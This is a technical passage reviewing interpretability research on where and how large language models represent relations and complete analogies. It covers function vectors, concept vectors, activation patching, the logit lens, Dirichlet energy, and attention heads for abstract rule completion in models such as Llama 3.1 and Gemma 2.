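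They first built vectors for 118 familiar relations. They refined each one by adjusting its numbers until it gave better answers on a small set of word pairs, about 20 for some relations, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. Given a new source pair such as "nose : scent", they added each vector in turn and measured how likely the model was to produce "scent" from "nose". They converted these probabilities into weights $w_z$, one for each relation $z$, and combined the vectors:

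$$v_C = \sum_{z} w_z v_z$$

Adding this composite vector to a prompt with "antenna" should help the model find the matching word. Kang and colleagues report that composite vectors markedly improved performance on the far analogies and on analogy questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) reports a similar gain for spatial relations in images that were not used to build the vectors, such as "above-left".

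A relation shown by one pair can therefore be approximated to a useful degree as a mixture of familiar relations. Kang and colleagues trained both the vectors and the weighting to produce correct answers, using 2,430 analogies for the weighting. The model can use the composite vector as an input, but it may not build such a mixture when it completes an analogy unaided.

### When the model no longer needs the examples

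Another way to locate the relation is to find the layer after which the model can perform the task without attending to the examples. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, blocked attention to the examples from a given layer onward and repeated this for every starting layer. If the model still performs the task when the block starts at layer 16, the later tokens must have received enough information about the task before that layer. The tasks were translation and writing code, with five examples per prompt.

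| Model | Layers | Task | Examples no longer needed from about layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | French to English | 13 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | English to French | 16 | 0.50 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | Translation | 15–20 | 0.50–0.67 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 30 | Writing code | 19 | 0.63 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | Translation | 25 | 0.78 |

Performance in translation was near zero when the block started at an early layer, then rose steeply over a few layers and levelled off. Sia and colleagues call the point where it levelled off the point of task recognition. This is better evidence of a sharp boundary than the knockout results for analogies, because the block was moved one layer at a time, while the knockouts used a window of ten layers. Part of the steepness may come from the task, though. The model will tend to write either French or something else, even when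 neither is strongly favoured, so a gradual build-up inside the model could still produce a sudden jump in the score. On code, where Llama 2 performed poorly, the change was gradual.

The case for a general boundary is weaker because the boundary's relative depth ranges from about 0.4 to 0.8 across models, and in Llama 3.1 8B it moves by about three layers when the direction of translation changes.

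In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024), the same three researchers had earlier switched off all attention in one layer at a time. In LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, translation into French got worse when the layer was around 15 to 18, close to where the other method shows task recognition. But this also stops the model from reading the sentence it has to translate, so the damage may not come from losing the task.

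Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured how well the vectors at the final position separate one task from another. For each layer, they divided the spread of the vectors within a task by the distance between tasks:

$$\text{TDNV} = \sum_{t} \sum_{t' \neq t} \frac{\text{var}_t + \text{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_{t'} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\text{var}_t$ is the spread of the vectors for task $t$ around their average $\bar{h}_t$. A low value of the measure means that vectors for the same task are close together compared with vectors for different tasks. Because the measure is a ratio, overall growth in the residual stream cancels out. The value fell through the early layers and rose through the later ones in every type of model tested. It stayed flat in a model with random weights, so the pattern comes from training.

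The lowest point fell at the layer where task vectors worked best, and the logit lens began to reveal the answer at about the same layer. This supports the expected order, in which the model represents the task before it forms the answer. It is weaker evidence for two separate bands of layers, because the value changes gradually on both sides of the lowest point. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) traces how attention combines the examples in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and also places task identification in higher layers.

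### The same relation in different formats

Function vectors work in prompts very different from the ones they were extracted from, but this doesn't show that they represent the relation itself. A vector that represented the relation "antonym" should be much the same whether the examples are English word pairs, French word pairs or multiple-choice questions.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice), for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B.

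They ranked every attention head in two ways. One ranking used the AIE, averaged over all three formats, and the top heads gave function vectors. The other used RSA on each head's outputs. The score is the rank correlation between the matrix of cosine similarities for all pairs of prompts, $\text{RSM}_{\ell j}$, and a matrix $\text{DM}$ that has a 1 where two prompts share a relation and a 0 where they don't:

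$$\text{Concept-RSA}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho(\text{RSM}_{\ell j}, \text{DM})$$

An attention head scores highly if its output is similar for an English antonym prompt and a multiple-choice antonym question, but different for an antonym prompt and a plural prompt. A concept vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs.

Averaged over the heads in each layer, the AIE and RSA scores have similar profiles through the model. The individual heads hardly overlap:

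| Model | Layers | Shared heads in top 5 | In top 20 | In top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The last column is the overlap between two random sets of 100 heads. The overlaps are larger in the small models partly because 100 heads are about a tenth of all the heads in Llama 3.1 8B but only 2% in the 70B model. All four overlaps are above chance, but this could be mostly because the two sets of heads lie in similar layers. Two unrelated sets of 100 heads drawn from the same third of the layers would share about 29, 6, 38 and 6 heads in the four models respectively, which is close to the observed overlap in every model except Qwen2.5 72B.

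In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors cluster by prompt format. Two function vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors cluster by relation, although they retain some trace of the format.

### Steering the answer to "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues used ambiguous prompts to test whether the model responds to concept vectors. Each prompt mixed examples of one relation, such as antonyms, with English-to-French translations, and then gave a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". They then added antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats.

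| Source of the antonym vector | Largest gains with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", 31 points; "dou", 27 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". Answers in the multiple-choice prompts start with an opening bracket. The function vector therefore carried both the format and the relation, while the concept vector made the same English word more likely each time.

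This example is clearer than the overall result. It comes from the layer where each vector worked best on English examples, and the researchers tuned the vectors' strength and the number of heads for each model. Across relations and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched. Concept vectors had smaller effects that changed less with the format.

Concept vectors also rely partly on the prompt. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) tested an earlier version of the idea on the two Llama models. With no examples in the prompt, function vectors reached 58% accuracy in the 70B model, compared with 2% for concept vectors. A concept vector seems to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, but it can rarely make the model perform the task by itself.

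The 2025 version placed the concept-vector heads in early to middle layers. Adding the vectors worked best at layer 14 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 31 of 80 in the 70B model, relative depths of 0.44 and 0.39. When the prompt had only one example, concept vectors in the 70B model clustered by surface format, and the biggest improvement came with the second example. A four-term analogy has only one source pair, so it may not produce the format-independent vector that prompts with more examples do.

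The vectors sometimes represented the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. But Lee and colleagues found relational information much less often when models failed at analogies. The two results are compatible if models can usually identify the relation from several examples but often can't from a single pair.

The same study found no head that encoded "previous" or "next" consistently across formats. The best score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for verbal relations. Yet the 70B model got 98% of the "previous" and "next" items right on familiar lists such as weekdays. The model can evidently apply a relation without using the same linear code for it across formats, although the method would miss a shared nonlinear code.

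### Does patching within one format create the split?

The separation between the two sets of heads might come from how the researchers measured causal effects. When the intact and corrupted prompts have the same format, the output of a head that carries "antonym, in multiple-choice form" also matches the format of the corrupted prompt, so the test could favour format-specific heads over heads that carry only "antonym".

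Opiełka and colleagues had partly addressed this in 2025 by calculating the causal scores for antonyms over all three formats instead of English alone. The two sets of top 100 heads overlapped by 89%. But each patch stayed within one format, so this change alone could not answer the objection.

In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues patched activations between prompt formats in Llama 3.1 70B, for example from open-ended English prompts into corrupted French ones. In all six combinations of formats, the five most effective heads included between one and four of the top function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads. Head 18 in layer 31 was among the five in every combination.

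The reply is strong for four of the six combinations, where the largest average effect of any head was between 0.12 and 0.41. When the destination was a multiple-choice prompt, the largest effect was only 0.02 from English and 0.01 from French. The ranking of heads means little when effects are that small, so those two combinations aren't evidence for or against the split.

Patching from multiple choice into English did work, with a maximum effect of 0.23, even though function vectors from the two formats are nearly at right angles. This may be because the vectors share a small component that affects the model's output but barely changes their overall similarity. If so, function vectors are less tied to format than their clustering suggests.

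The method patches one head at a time, so it would miss heads that have an effect only when several change together. Concept-vector heads may therefore have more effect in normal use than patching them individually shows. The steering results can't settle this, because they show only that the model can respond to a vector added at ten or fifteen times its natural strength, not that it responds to the vector in normal use.

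### Two mechanisms in the same layers

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and only a few heads in the whole model have a measurable causal effect. Averaging over a layer hides which heads these are. It also hides that the heads that drive the answer are largely separate from those that represent the relation consistently across formats, because the layer averages for causal effect and format-independent coding would rise in much the same layers.

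This matters most when testing causal specificity. Disabling the whole band would remove both sets of heads, so we couldn't tell from a drop in accuracy which set the model needed. It would be more informative to disable each set separately and, as a control, the same number of other heads from the same layers.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two ways the two sets of heads might be related. Concept-vector heads may detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which then carry out the task. The concept-vector heads would then have to sit at least one layer earlier, a difference that could easily be hidden when the two sets have similar average layers. Alternatively, the concept-vector heads may be a backup that has little effect while the function-vector heads are working. In that case, disabling the function-vector heads should increase the causal effect of the concept-vector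 heads. Under the first explanation, it should instead reduce that effect, because the concept-vector heads would act mainly through the function-vector heads.

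## How the answer forms in the later layers

After the relation reaches the final position, the model still has to apply it to the new item and turn the result into a prediction. In the Paris example, it has to combine "capital of" with "Berlin" and give "Germany" the highest score. With word vectors, adding a fixed offset applies the relation, as when "king" becomes "queen". Some researchers have found signs that transformers also apply at least some relations this way.

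### Poland first, then Warsaw

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used the logit lens to follow the final position through GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. One of their prompts gives Mogadishu as the capital of Somalia and then asks for the capital of Poland. Another version begins by stating that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. The lens gives nonsense up to layer 11. From layer 14 onward, it ranks these tokens first:

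| Layer (of 24) | Model has to recall the answer | Prompt already contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | "St" | "St" |
| 15 | "Poland" | "St" |
| 16–18 | "Poland" | "Warsaw" |
| 19–23 | "Warsaw" | "Warsaw" |

Merullo and colleagues treat "capital of" as a function and Poland as its argument, and they divide the recall version into three phases. In argument formation (layers 15 to 18), "Poland" ranks first. In function application (layer 19), "Warsaw" replaces it. In saturation (layers 20 to 23), "Warsaw" stays first. If the Paris analogy followed the same phases, "Berlin" would rank first for a few layers before "Germany" replaced it.

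Merullo and colleagues tested six models: four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J with 28 layers and BLOOM 176B with 70. The tasks were naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories, putting 1,567 verbs into the past tense, and capitalising a colour word. On average, most of the models showed the same shift from argument to answer, and deeper models showed it more clearly. The shift happened at similar relative depths, which they put at about two-thirds of the way through the model. In the Poland example it happened somewhat later, at layer 19 of 24 (0.79).

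The capitals prompt names the relation, so the experiment isolates the step of applying it. The capitalisation task is closer to an analogy, because the model must infer what to do from a single example answer ("Silver" instead of "silver").

The switch at layer 19 looks abrupt partly because the table shows only the top token. Suppose "Poland" leads "Warsaw" by 5 points after layer 16 and each later layer reduces the lead by 2. The lead is 3 after layer 17, 1 after layer 18 and −1 after layer 19, so the top token changes in a single layer even though the lead shrinks at a steady rate. Merullo and colleagues report a gradual change in the difference between the two scores, so the switch in the table is weak evidence of a sharp boundary.

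The names of the phases can also mislead, because an item can rank first without the model applying the function at that position. When the prompt contained only the question about Poland, with no example before it, "Poland" ranked first in layers 18 to 22. In layer 23 the top token was "The", the first word of GPT-2 Medium's answer, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw".

### Moving the update to another prompt

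In the Poland example, the MLP in layer 19 changes "Poland" to "Warsaw". The vector it adds to the residual stream might encode "Warsaw" itself, or it might encode the difference between a country and its capital. In the second case, adding the vector to a stream that represents China should give "Beijing".

Merullo and colleagues tested this using prompts with no hint about capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". GPT-2 Medium normally continues the pattern with "China". When they replaced the output of every MLP in layers 18 to 23 with the vector saved from the Poland prompt, "Beijing" became the top token.

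The method worked less well across the whole test set. The right word became the top token for 21.3% of countries, 53.5% of words to capitalise and 7.8% of verbs. The typical rank of the right capital improved from about 10th to about 3rd. The vector had no real effect for about 37% of countries, perhaps because the model had only weakly learned the capitals of less familiar countries. Still, each vector came from a single prompt, and a vector that encoded only "Warsaw" would not have promoted other capitals.

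Replacing six MLPs also removes their normal output, which could by itself help the new answer. The capitalisation task has a control for this. Accuracy was 4.5% with the top third of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs removed and 29.5% with the capitalisation vector in their place, compared with 41% for the intact model. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it reduced accuracy to zero. These results show that the gain came from the vector and not just from removing the MLPs.

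Inserting the vector at a single layer raised the right word's rank, but not to first place. The improvement was about the same at any layer from 18 onward, so the experiment doesn't tie the function to layer 19. Merullo and colleagues suggest that several MLPs in a row normally make similar small updates. In GPT-J, the capitalisation vector transferred well, but the vectors for capital cities and the past tense had weaker effects.

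An offset of this kind can't explain every relation, as discussed earlier for antonyms. That problem doesn't arise in the three main tasks because each goes in only one direction.

### Recalling an answer or copying it

When the prompt already states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, GPT-2 Medium skips the "Poland" phase and ranks "Warsaw" first from layer 16. Attention heads can copy the answer from earlier in the prompt, so the model does not have to transform "Poland". The shift from argument to answer also disappears across the capitals data when the prompt contains the answer.

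If later MLPs recall answers and attention copies them, removing those MLPs should damage recall more than copying. Merullo and colleagues removed MLPs from each model, starting from the last layer. In BLOOM 176B, removing 24 MLPs reduced accuracy on the colour task by 17% when the model could copy the answer. When it had to change the word's capitalisation, accuracy fell by 73%, to 1%. The prompts for the two versions differed by one character in the example answer.

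This is fairly good evidence of causal specificity, one of the four tests of a clean boundary, because the same damage affected one function much more than another. But the 24 MLPs lie in the top third of BLOOM's layers, a range too broad to show where the function begins. The experiment also lacks the reverse case, in which damage to other components would impair copying and spare recall.

The pattern also depends on the relation. Merullo and colleagues tested GPT-2 Medium on three relations that are not one-to-one: the kind of animal something is, a person's nationality and a country's official language. The argument hardly rose, even though the model answered 73% of the nationality questions and 71% of the language questions correctly. Among one-to-one relations, the argument rose for adding "un-" to an adjective but mostly not for forming plurals.

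This limits how much the result can explain about analogies such as the one ending in *1984*. George Orwell wrote several books, so the mapping from book to author is not one-to-one. Neither are two of the other relations that Lee and colleagues used in their repair experiment, "composer of" and "official language of". The models they studied may complete these analogies in some other way.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that early layers may add facts about an item at the item's own position, and that attention may then move this information to the final position. The model would copy the bare item and transform it later only when this earlier route was unavailable. This is speculative, but it would fit the finding that "1984" itself carries relational information.

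### Does the intermediate step always appear?

The exchange between "Poland" and "Warsaw" suggests that a model works towards an answer through readable steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested whether this also holds for tasks with a hidden intermediate step. In one task, the model has to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". The prompt contains ten examples that show only the input and the final answer, so the model has to infer the rule, as in an analogy with ten source pairs.

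The researchers looked for the intermediate word with the logit lens and measured its presence by reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth. Each example's score was the highest reciprocal rank at any layer and position in the query. The main model was Llama 3 3B, which has 28 layers.

For antonyms in Spanish, the intermediate word appeared clearly before the answer. When the task was to go from a film to its director's year of birth, the director never became readable, even when the model gave the right year. "Add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double" have the same structure, but their intermediate results showed up differently. Individual examples mostly scored either low or high, with 82% below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

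Khandelwal and Pavlick then asked whether a single offset could explain the tasks with no visible middle step. For each task, they fitted one offset, a vector from the input's embedding (its vector before layer 0) to the answer's vector in the unembedding matrix. They fitted it on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the offset fitted a task, the less often the intermediate word appeared ($r^2 = 0.65$). In four other models, $r^2$ ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

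The model may therefore go directly from input to answer when one offset covers most of the distance. However, the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. Only 12 of the 18 tasks had enough correct answers for the analysis, and three of those 12 combine antonyms with translation. When the researchers used a form of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens, $r^2$ fell to 0.30.

Where the intermediate step is visible, a patching experiment gives evidence that it is real. Suppose the model is translating the antonym of "philosophical" into German, and its vector carries the intermediate word "practical". If a researcher copies that vector into a run that should produce the Spanish antonym of "bogus", the model's output should shift towards "práctico". Khandelwal and Pavlick found this kind of shift on average when they inserted the vector at layer 18 of 28. The effect was modest, and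 even smaller for questions about companies.

The absence of a visible step is harder to interpret. The method searched only for the first token of each intermediate answer, which for Martin Scorsese would probably be "Martin". A model could represent the director without favouring that token. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that their methods can decode only part of what the model represents. Their results show that the readable sequence of steps varies between tasks, but a step that the lens doesn't detect may still have occurred.

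### Analogy as a mapping between domains

In the Poland example, the offset leads from a country to its capital. An analogy also allows an offset in the other direction, from one domain to the other. The Paris example then has a French domain (Paris and France) and a German one (Berlin and Germany), and the mapping takes Paris to Berlin and France to Germany. If the four vectors form a parallelogram, both approaches give the same answer:

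$$\text{Germany} = \text{Berlin} + (\text{France} - \text{Paris}) = \text{France} + (\text{Berlin} - \text{Paris})$$

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented facts to see how a transformer learns the mapping between domains. They call this mapping a functor, a term from category theory for a mapping that preserves the relations within a structure.

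The default task has 20 entities in two groups of ten. Each entity has a counterpart in the other group with the same relations, so if "A r B" is a fact in one group, "A′ r B′" is a fact in the other. A functor token, $f$, stands for the mapping between counterparts, so "A f" continues with "A′". The researchers left some of these mappings out of training and tested whether the model could complete them. It could succeed only by using the relations that the two counterparts share.

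The default test holds out 10% of ten pairs, so each run has only one unseen mapping, and the reported results average three runs. Minegishi and colleagues also saw generalisation with 100 entities, which makes a lucky result less likely.

Their default model has one layer and one attention head. In training, it first memorised the facts, then learned to combine two facts, and only later completed unseen analogies. They explain its method in two steps. The head at the functor token reads the source entity and copies its vector to that position. The residual stream adds this copy to the functor's own vector, and the sum is close to the vector for the target:

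$$e_t \approx e_s + f$$

Here $e_s$ is the source entity and $e_t$ is its counterpart. To check the equation, the researchers measured whether $e_t - e_s$ pointed in the same direction as $f$. The match improved as the model got better at the analogies. Attention from the functor token to the source increased somewhat earlier.

A single layer can therefore complete this kind of analogy, so analogies don't always require a sequence of bands. But this task is easier than the Paris example because the functor token specifies the mapping and training has already organised the entities. A model that has to infer a mapping from the prompt may need more layers. When Minegishi and colleagues replaced the functor token with examples of corresponding entities, the model could still learn the task, but its accuracy levelled off lower.

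### Measuring alignment with Dirichlet energy

For one functor vector to work for every entity, the two groups need to have the same arrangement. Minegishi and colleagues measured this with Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between counterparts:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

The vector $h_i$ represents entity $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if entities $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 if they aren't. Take four invented points, where A′ is the counterpart of A and B′ is the counterpart of B:

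| | A | B | A′ | B′ | Squared distance A–A′ | Squared distance B–B′ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| After alignment | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 9 | 9 | 36 |

The energy is twice the sum of the two distances because the formula counts each pair in both orders. Before alignment, the offset from A to its counterpart is (4, 3), and the offset from B to its counterpart is (−4, 3). After alignment, both offsets are (0, 3).

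Energy, however, measures how close counterparts are, not whether they share an offset. If A′ and B′ moved to (0, 10) and (4, 10), the single offset (0, 10) would fit both pairs exactly, but the energy would rise to 400. Energy also depends on vector length. Halving every coordinate in the "before" row would reduce the energy from 100 to 25, lower than in the aligned arrangement, even though the counterparts would be no better aligned.

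In the one-layer model, energy fell substantially before performance on unseen analogies improved. A version with 1,000 relation labels learned to complete the analogies but later lost the ability, and energy rose again as performance declined. Minegishi and colleagues also found that energy could rise slightly after accuracy had levelled off, because the vectors kept getting longer during training.

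### Why shared properties align representations

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) propose a reason why training would align counterparts. Suppose a model learns that chairs and sofas are both used for resting. Because both items must produce the same answer, training pushes their internal vectors in a common direction. If the model then learns that a sofa is furniture, the nearby vector for "chair" tends to produce "furniture" as well. Xu and colleagues proved this for a simplified one-layer transformer and found that the order of training matters. GPT-2 completed 100% of such analogies when it learned the shared property first, but only 0.7% when it learned about the similarity last. In Qwen-3-8B, which has 36 layers, the figures were 75% and 34%. They also proved that in a stack of purely linear layers, the alignment between items with the same answer increases, or at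 least doesn't fall much, from one layer to the next. GPT-2 showed a similar trend. The theory gives a reason to expect alignment to increase with depth, but it concerns facts learned in training, not relations inferred from a prompt.

### Falling energy in Gemma 2

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in pretrained models. They used a prompt with invented entities, each written in angle brackets as the letter "e" and a number. The prompt links e1 to e2 by relation "a" and to e3 by relation "b", and it links e6 to e4 by "a" and to e7 by "b". It then pairs e1 with e6 as counterparts and ends just before the number of e3's counterpart. Because "b" links e1 to e3, it must also link e6 to e3's counterpart, so the answer is 7.

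They used the logit lens to track the probability of "7" at the final position and calculated the energy of the entities' vectors after each layer. In Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Gemma-2-9B (42 layers), the energy began to fall in the later layers, and the probability of the right answer rose at about the same point. These changes happened from layer to layer with fixed weights, whereas in the toy model they happened over the course of training.

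In Gemma-2-2B, the two groups of entities were only weakly aligned at layer 7 (relative depth 0.27) but had a clear common arrangement by layer 21 (relative depth 0.81). These layers are on either side of the fall in energy, so they don't show where any boundary lies. Plots of the other layers show the alignment developing gradually.

The result depends on a fairly specific prompt. In the main version, Gemma-2-2B gave "7" a probability of 74%. Removing the angle brackets and the letter "e" lowered this to 9% and made "6" more likely than "7". The researchers found the same relationship between energy and the right answer in longer prompts and in a Llama model, but they don't say which one, so its relative depths can't be compared with Gemma's.

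They also tested Gemma-2-9B on 868 multiple-choice questions from E-KAR, a set of analogies in natural language. Each question asks which pair of words has the same relation as a given pair. The energy between the source pair and the correct option fell with depth, and the probability of that option then rose in later layers. This extends the finding beyond invented symbols. But they tracked energy only for the correct option. If the wrong options moved just as close to the source pair, the fall in energy would not help the model pick the correct one.

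### Does the alignment produce the answer?

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and that they have yet to run stronger tests, such as activation patching. One such test would disturb Gemma's arrangement of the entities while changing the rest of the activations as little as possible. If the model uses the arrangement, the probability of "7" should fall.

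Timing provides a weaker test. The researchers measured energy at the entities' positions but read the answer at the final position. Alignment in one layer can affect the answer only from the next layer onward, so if alignment produces the answer, it should appear slightly before the answer does. The results for E-KAR fit this order. In the main experiment, the order is less clear because the two changes happened so close together.

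The entities' vectors might also converge in the later layers even if the model did not use the relations, because each position prepares a prediction of its own next token and the entities in this prompt have similar continuations. A useful control would be to measure the distance between entities that are not counterparts. If that distance fell just as much, the lower energy would reflect a general convergence. Dividing the distance between counterparts by the distance between other entities would also cancel out any overall change in the length of the vectors.

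Vector length probably doesn't explain the fall in energy by itself, since the residual stream tends to grow with depth, which would raise the energy. But if counterparts began to line up in the middle layers while all the vectors were getting longer, the energy might stay level or even rise, so alignment may start in an earlier layer than the fall in energy.

The logit lens can make the answer seem to form later than it does. Minegishi and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B to predict the correct option, and its accuracy typically rose in earlier layers than the lens showed. The activations therefore contained information about the answer before the unembedding matrix could decode it. Some of what looks like the model forming the answer in later layers may be the model converting it into a token.

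The timing also changes with the task. When Minegishi and colleagues increased the number of entities in each domain from four to seven, the probability of the right answer peaked in later layers. They take this as a sign that more complex analogies need more computation. The longer prompts also contained more examples of the mapping, so the number of entities may not be the only cause. In the story analogies that Lee and colleagues studied, alignment between matching stories was strongest in the middle layers. Alignment may appear later for invented entities because a model has to work out their roles from the prompt alone, whereas the stories use familiar words.

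## Abstract rule completion: three kinds of attention head in sequence

A model needs no stored knowledge to complete an identity rule such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of attention head that do different jobs in this task, in early, intermediate and later layers. This finding is probably the strongest evidence so far that a model can complete something like an analogy in ordered stages.

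The main model was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of random tokens such as "ptest" and "yi" so that the model had no familiar associations to rely on. The model completed 95% of 2,000 prompts correctly.

### One prompt, step by step

Take this prompt, with made-up words and a caret between items:

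```
dax ^ wug ^ dax
fep ^ tog ^ fep
mib ^ zup ^
```

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "mib". The final position is the last caret.

The rule first becomes visible at the second "dax". Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare that token with earlier ones and attend to the first "dax". They retrieve mainly its place in the example ("first item"), whereas an ordinary copying head would retrieve the word itself. The vector at the second "dax" then carries a marker of its role, which Yang and colleagues call A. The same happens at the second "fep". If the example were "dax wug wug", the heads would attend from the last "wug" to the first one, retrieve "second item" and mark the role as B.

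Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, work at the final position. The missing item is the third in its line, so these heads attend to the third item of each complete example and read the role stored there. That role is A in both examples, so the heads predict that the next role is A, but the model has not yet chosen a token.

Retrieval heads, in later layers, also work at the final position. They attend to the item in the unfinished line that has role A, which is "mib", and copy it. The role works like a pointer in a computer program, which gives the location of some content instead of the content. For this to work, "mib" must also carry a marker for A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds this marker to the residual stream at "mib", because earlier research by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that models link entities to their attributes in this way.

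If this account is right, the three steps must happen in order, because symbolic induction heads use the output of symbol abstraction heads, retrieval heads use the resulting prediction, and no head can use the output of another head in its own layer. But three layers would be enough for this, and nothing in the architecture requires the model to spread the steps across 80.

### Separating the role from the token

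In most pairs of prompts, a change of rule also changes the answer, so a successful patch could have carried either one. Yang and colleagues built two contrasts to separate them:

| Contrast | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 1's answer if the patch carries the role | Run 1's answer if the patch carries the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | dax wug dax, fep tog fep, mib zup → "mib" | wug dax dax, tog fep fep, zup mib → "mib" | "zup" | "mib" |
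| Token | dax wug dax, fep tog fep, mib zup → "mib" | dax wug dax, fep tog fep, zup mib → "zup" | "mib" | "zup" |

In each contrast, the researchers copied an activation from run 2 into run 1. The two runs of the role contrast have the same answer and the same third items, but "mib" has role A in run 1 and role B in run 2. A patch that carries role B should make the model produce "zup", the second item of the unfinished line in run 1. Since "zup" is not the right answer in either run, the patch cannot produce it just by carrying over an answer from run 2. In the token contrast, the rule stays the same and only the answer changes.

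To find symbol abstraction heads, the researchers applied the role contrast at the third item of each example. They used the same contrast at the final position to find symbolic induction heads, and the token contrast at the final position to find retrieval heads. Each head received a causal mediation score:

$$s = \left(f(c_1^*)[y^*] - f(c_1^*)[y]\right) - \left(f(c_1)[y^*] - f(c_1)[y]\right)$$

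Here $c_1$ is run 1, $c_1^*$ is run 1 after the patch, and $f$ gives the logit of a token. The original answer is $y$ ("mib"), and $y^*$ ("zup") is the answer that the patch should produce. If the logits of "mib" and "zup" are 14 and 10 before the patch and 12 and 11 after it, the logit of "zup" minus that of "mib" goes from −4 to −1, so the score is 3. The model still answers "mib", but the odds of "zup" against "mib" have risen by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20.

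Scores for single heads were much lower, so no single head determines the answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest symbol abstraction heads scored about 0.5 (a factor of 1.6), and the strongest heads of the other two types scored about 1 (a factor of 2.7).

The contrasts show that some heads carry information that doesn't depend on the token. It is less certain that this information should be called an "abstract variable", because A is always the first item in these rules and B is always the second. A head that carried only the instruction "copy the first item" would pass the same test.

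### The evidence in Llama 3.1 70B

Yang and colleagues first patched the output of whole layers, one position at a time. The role contrast had an effect in early layers at the third items and in intermediate layers at the final position, while the token contrast had its effect in later layers at the final position. They then patched single heads and found the same pattern. The scores for the three types of head were largely unrelated, so different heads do the three jobs.

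The heads also attended to the expected positions. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the matching one, more strongly in the second example than in the first. Attention patterns show which positions a head reads from, but not what information it moves, so the researchers used RSA to test whether each part of a head was more similar across prompts that shared a role or prompts that shared a token.

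| Head type | Part of the head | Correlation with role | Correlation with token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Queries | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Symbol abstraction | Keys | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Symbol abstraction | Values | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Symbol abstraction | Output | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | Values | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | Output | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | Queries | 0.57 | 0.06 |
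| Retrieval | Keys | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Retrieval | Values | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Retrieval | Output | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs fit the account well. The main mismatch is in the keys of the symbol abstraction heads. These heads are supposed to compare tokens, so their keys should represent tokens, but the keys match the roles better. A small token component might be enough for the comparison, but the table doesn't show that the heads use one.

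The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads also keep some information about which tokens were used, so they are not purely symbolic. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably only approximates the three steps. They suggested that this might explain "content effects", where people and language models reason differently about different subject matter even when the logic is the same. The extended version leaves open whether the process is exact or approximate, because a linear probe trained to read the role with one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate with a completely different set. The outputs therefore also contain a code for the role that doesn't depend on the token.

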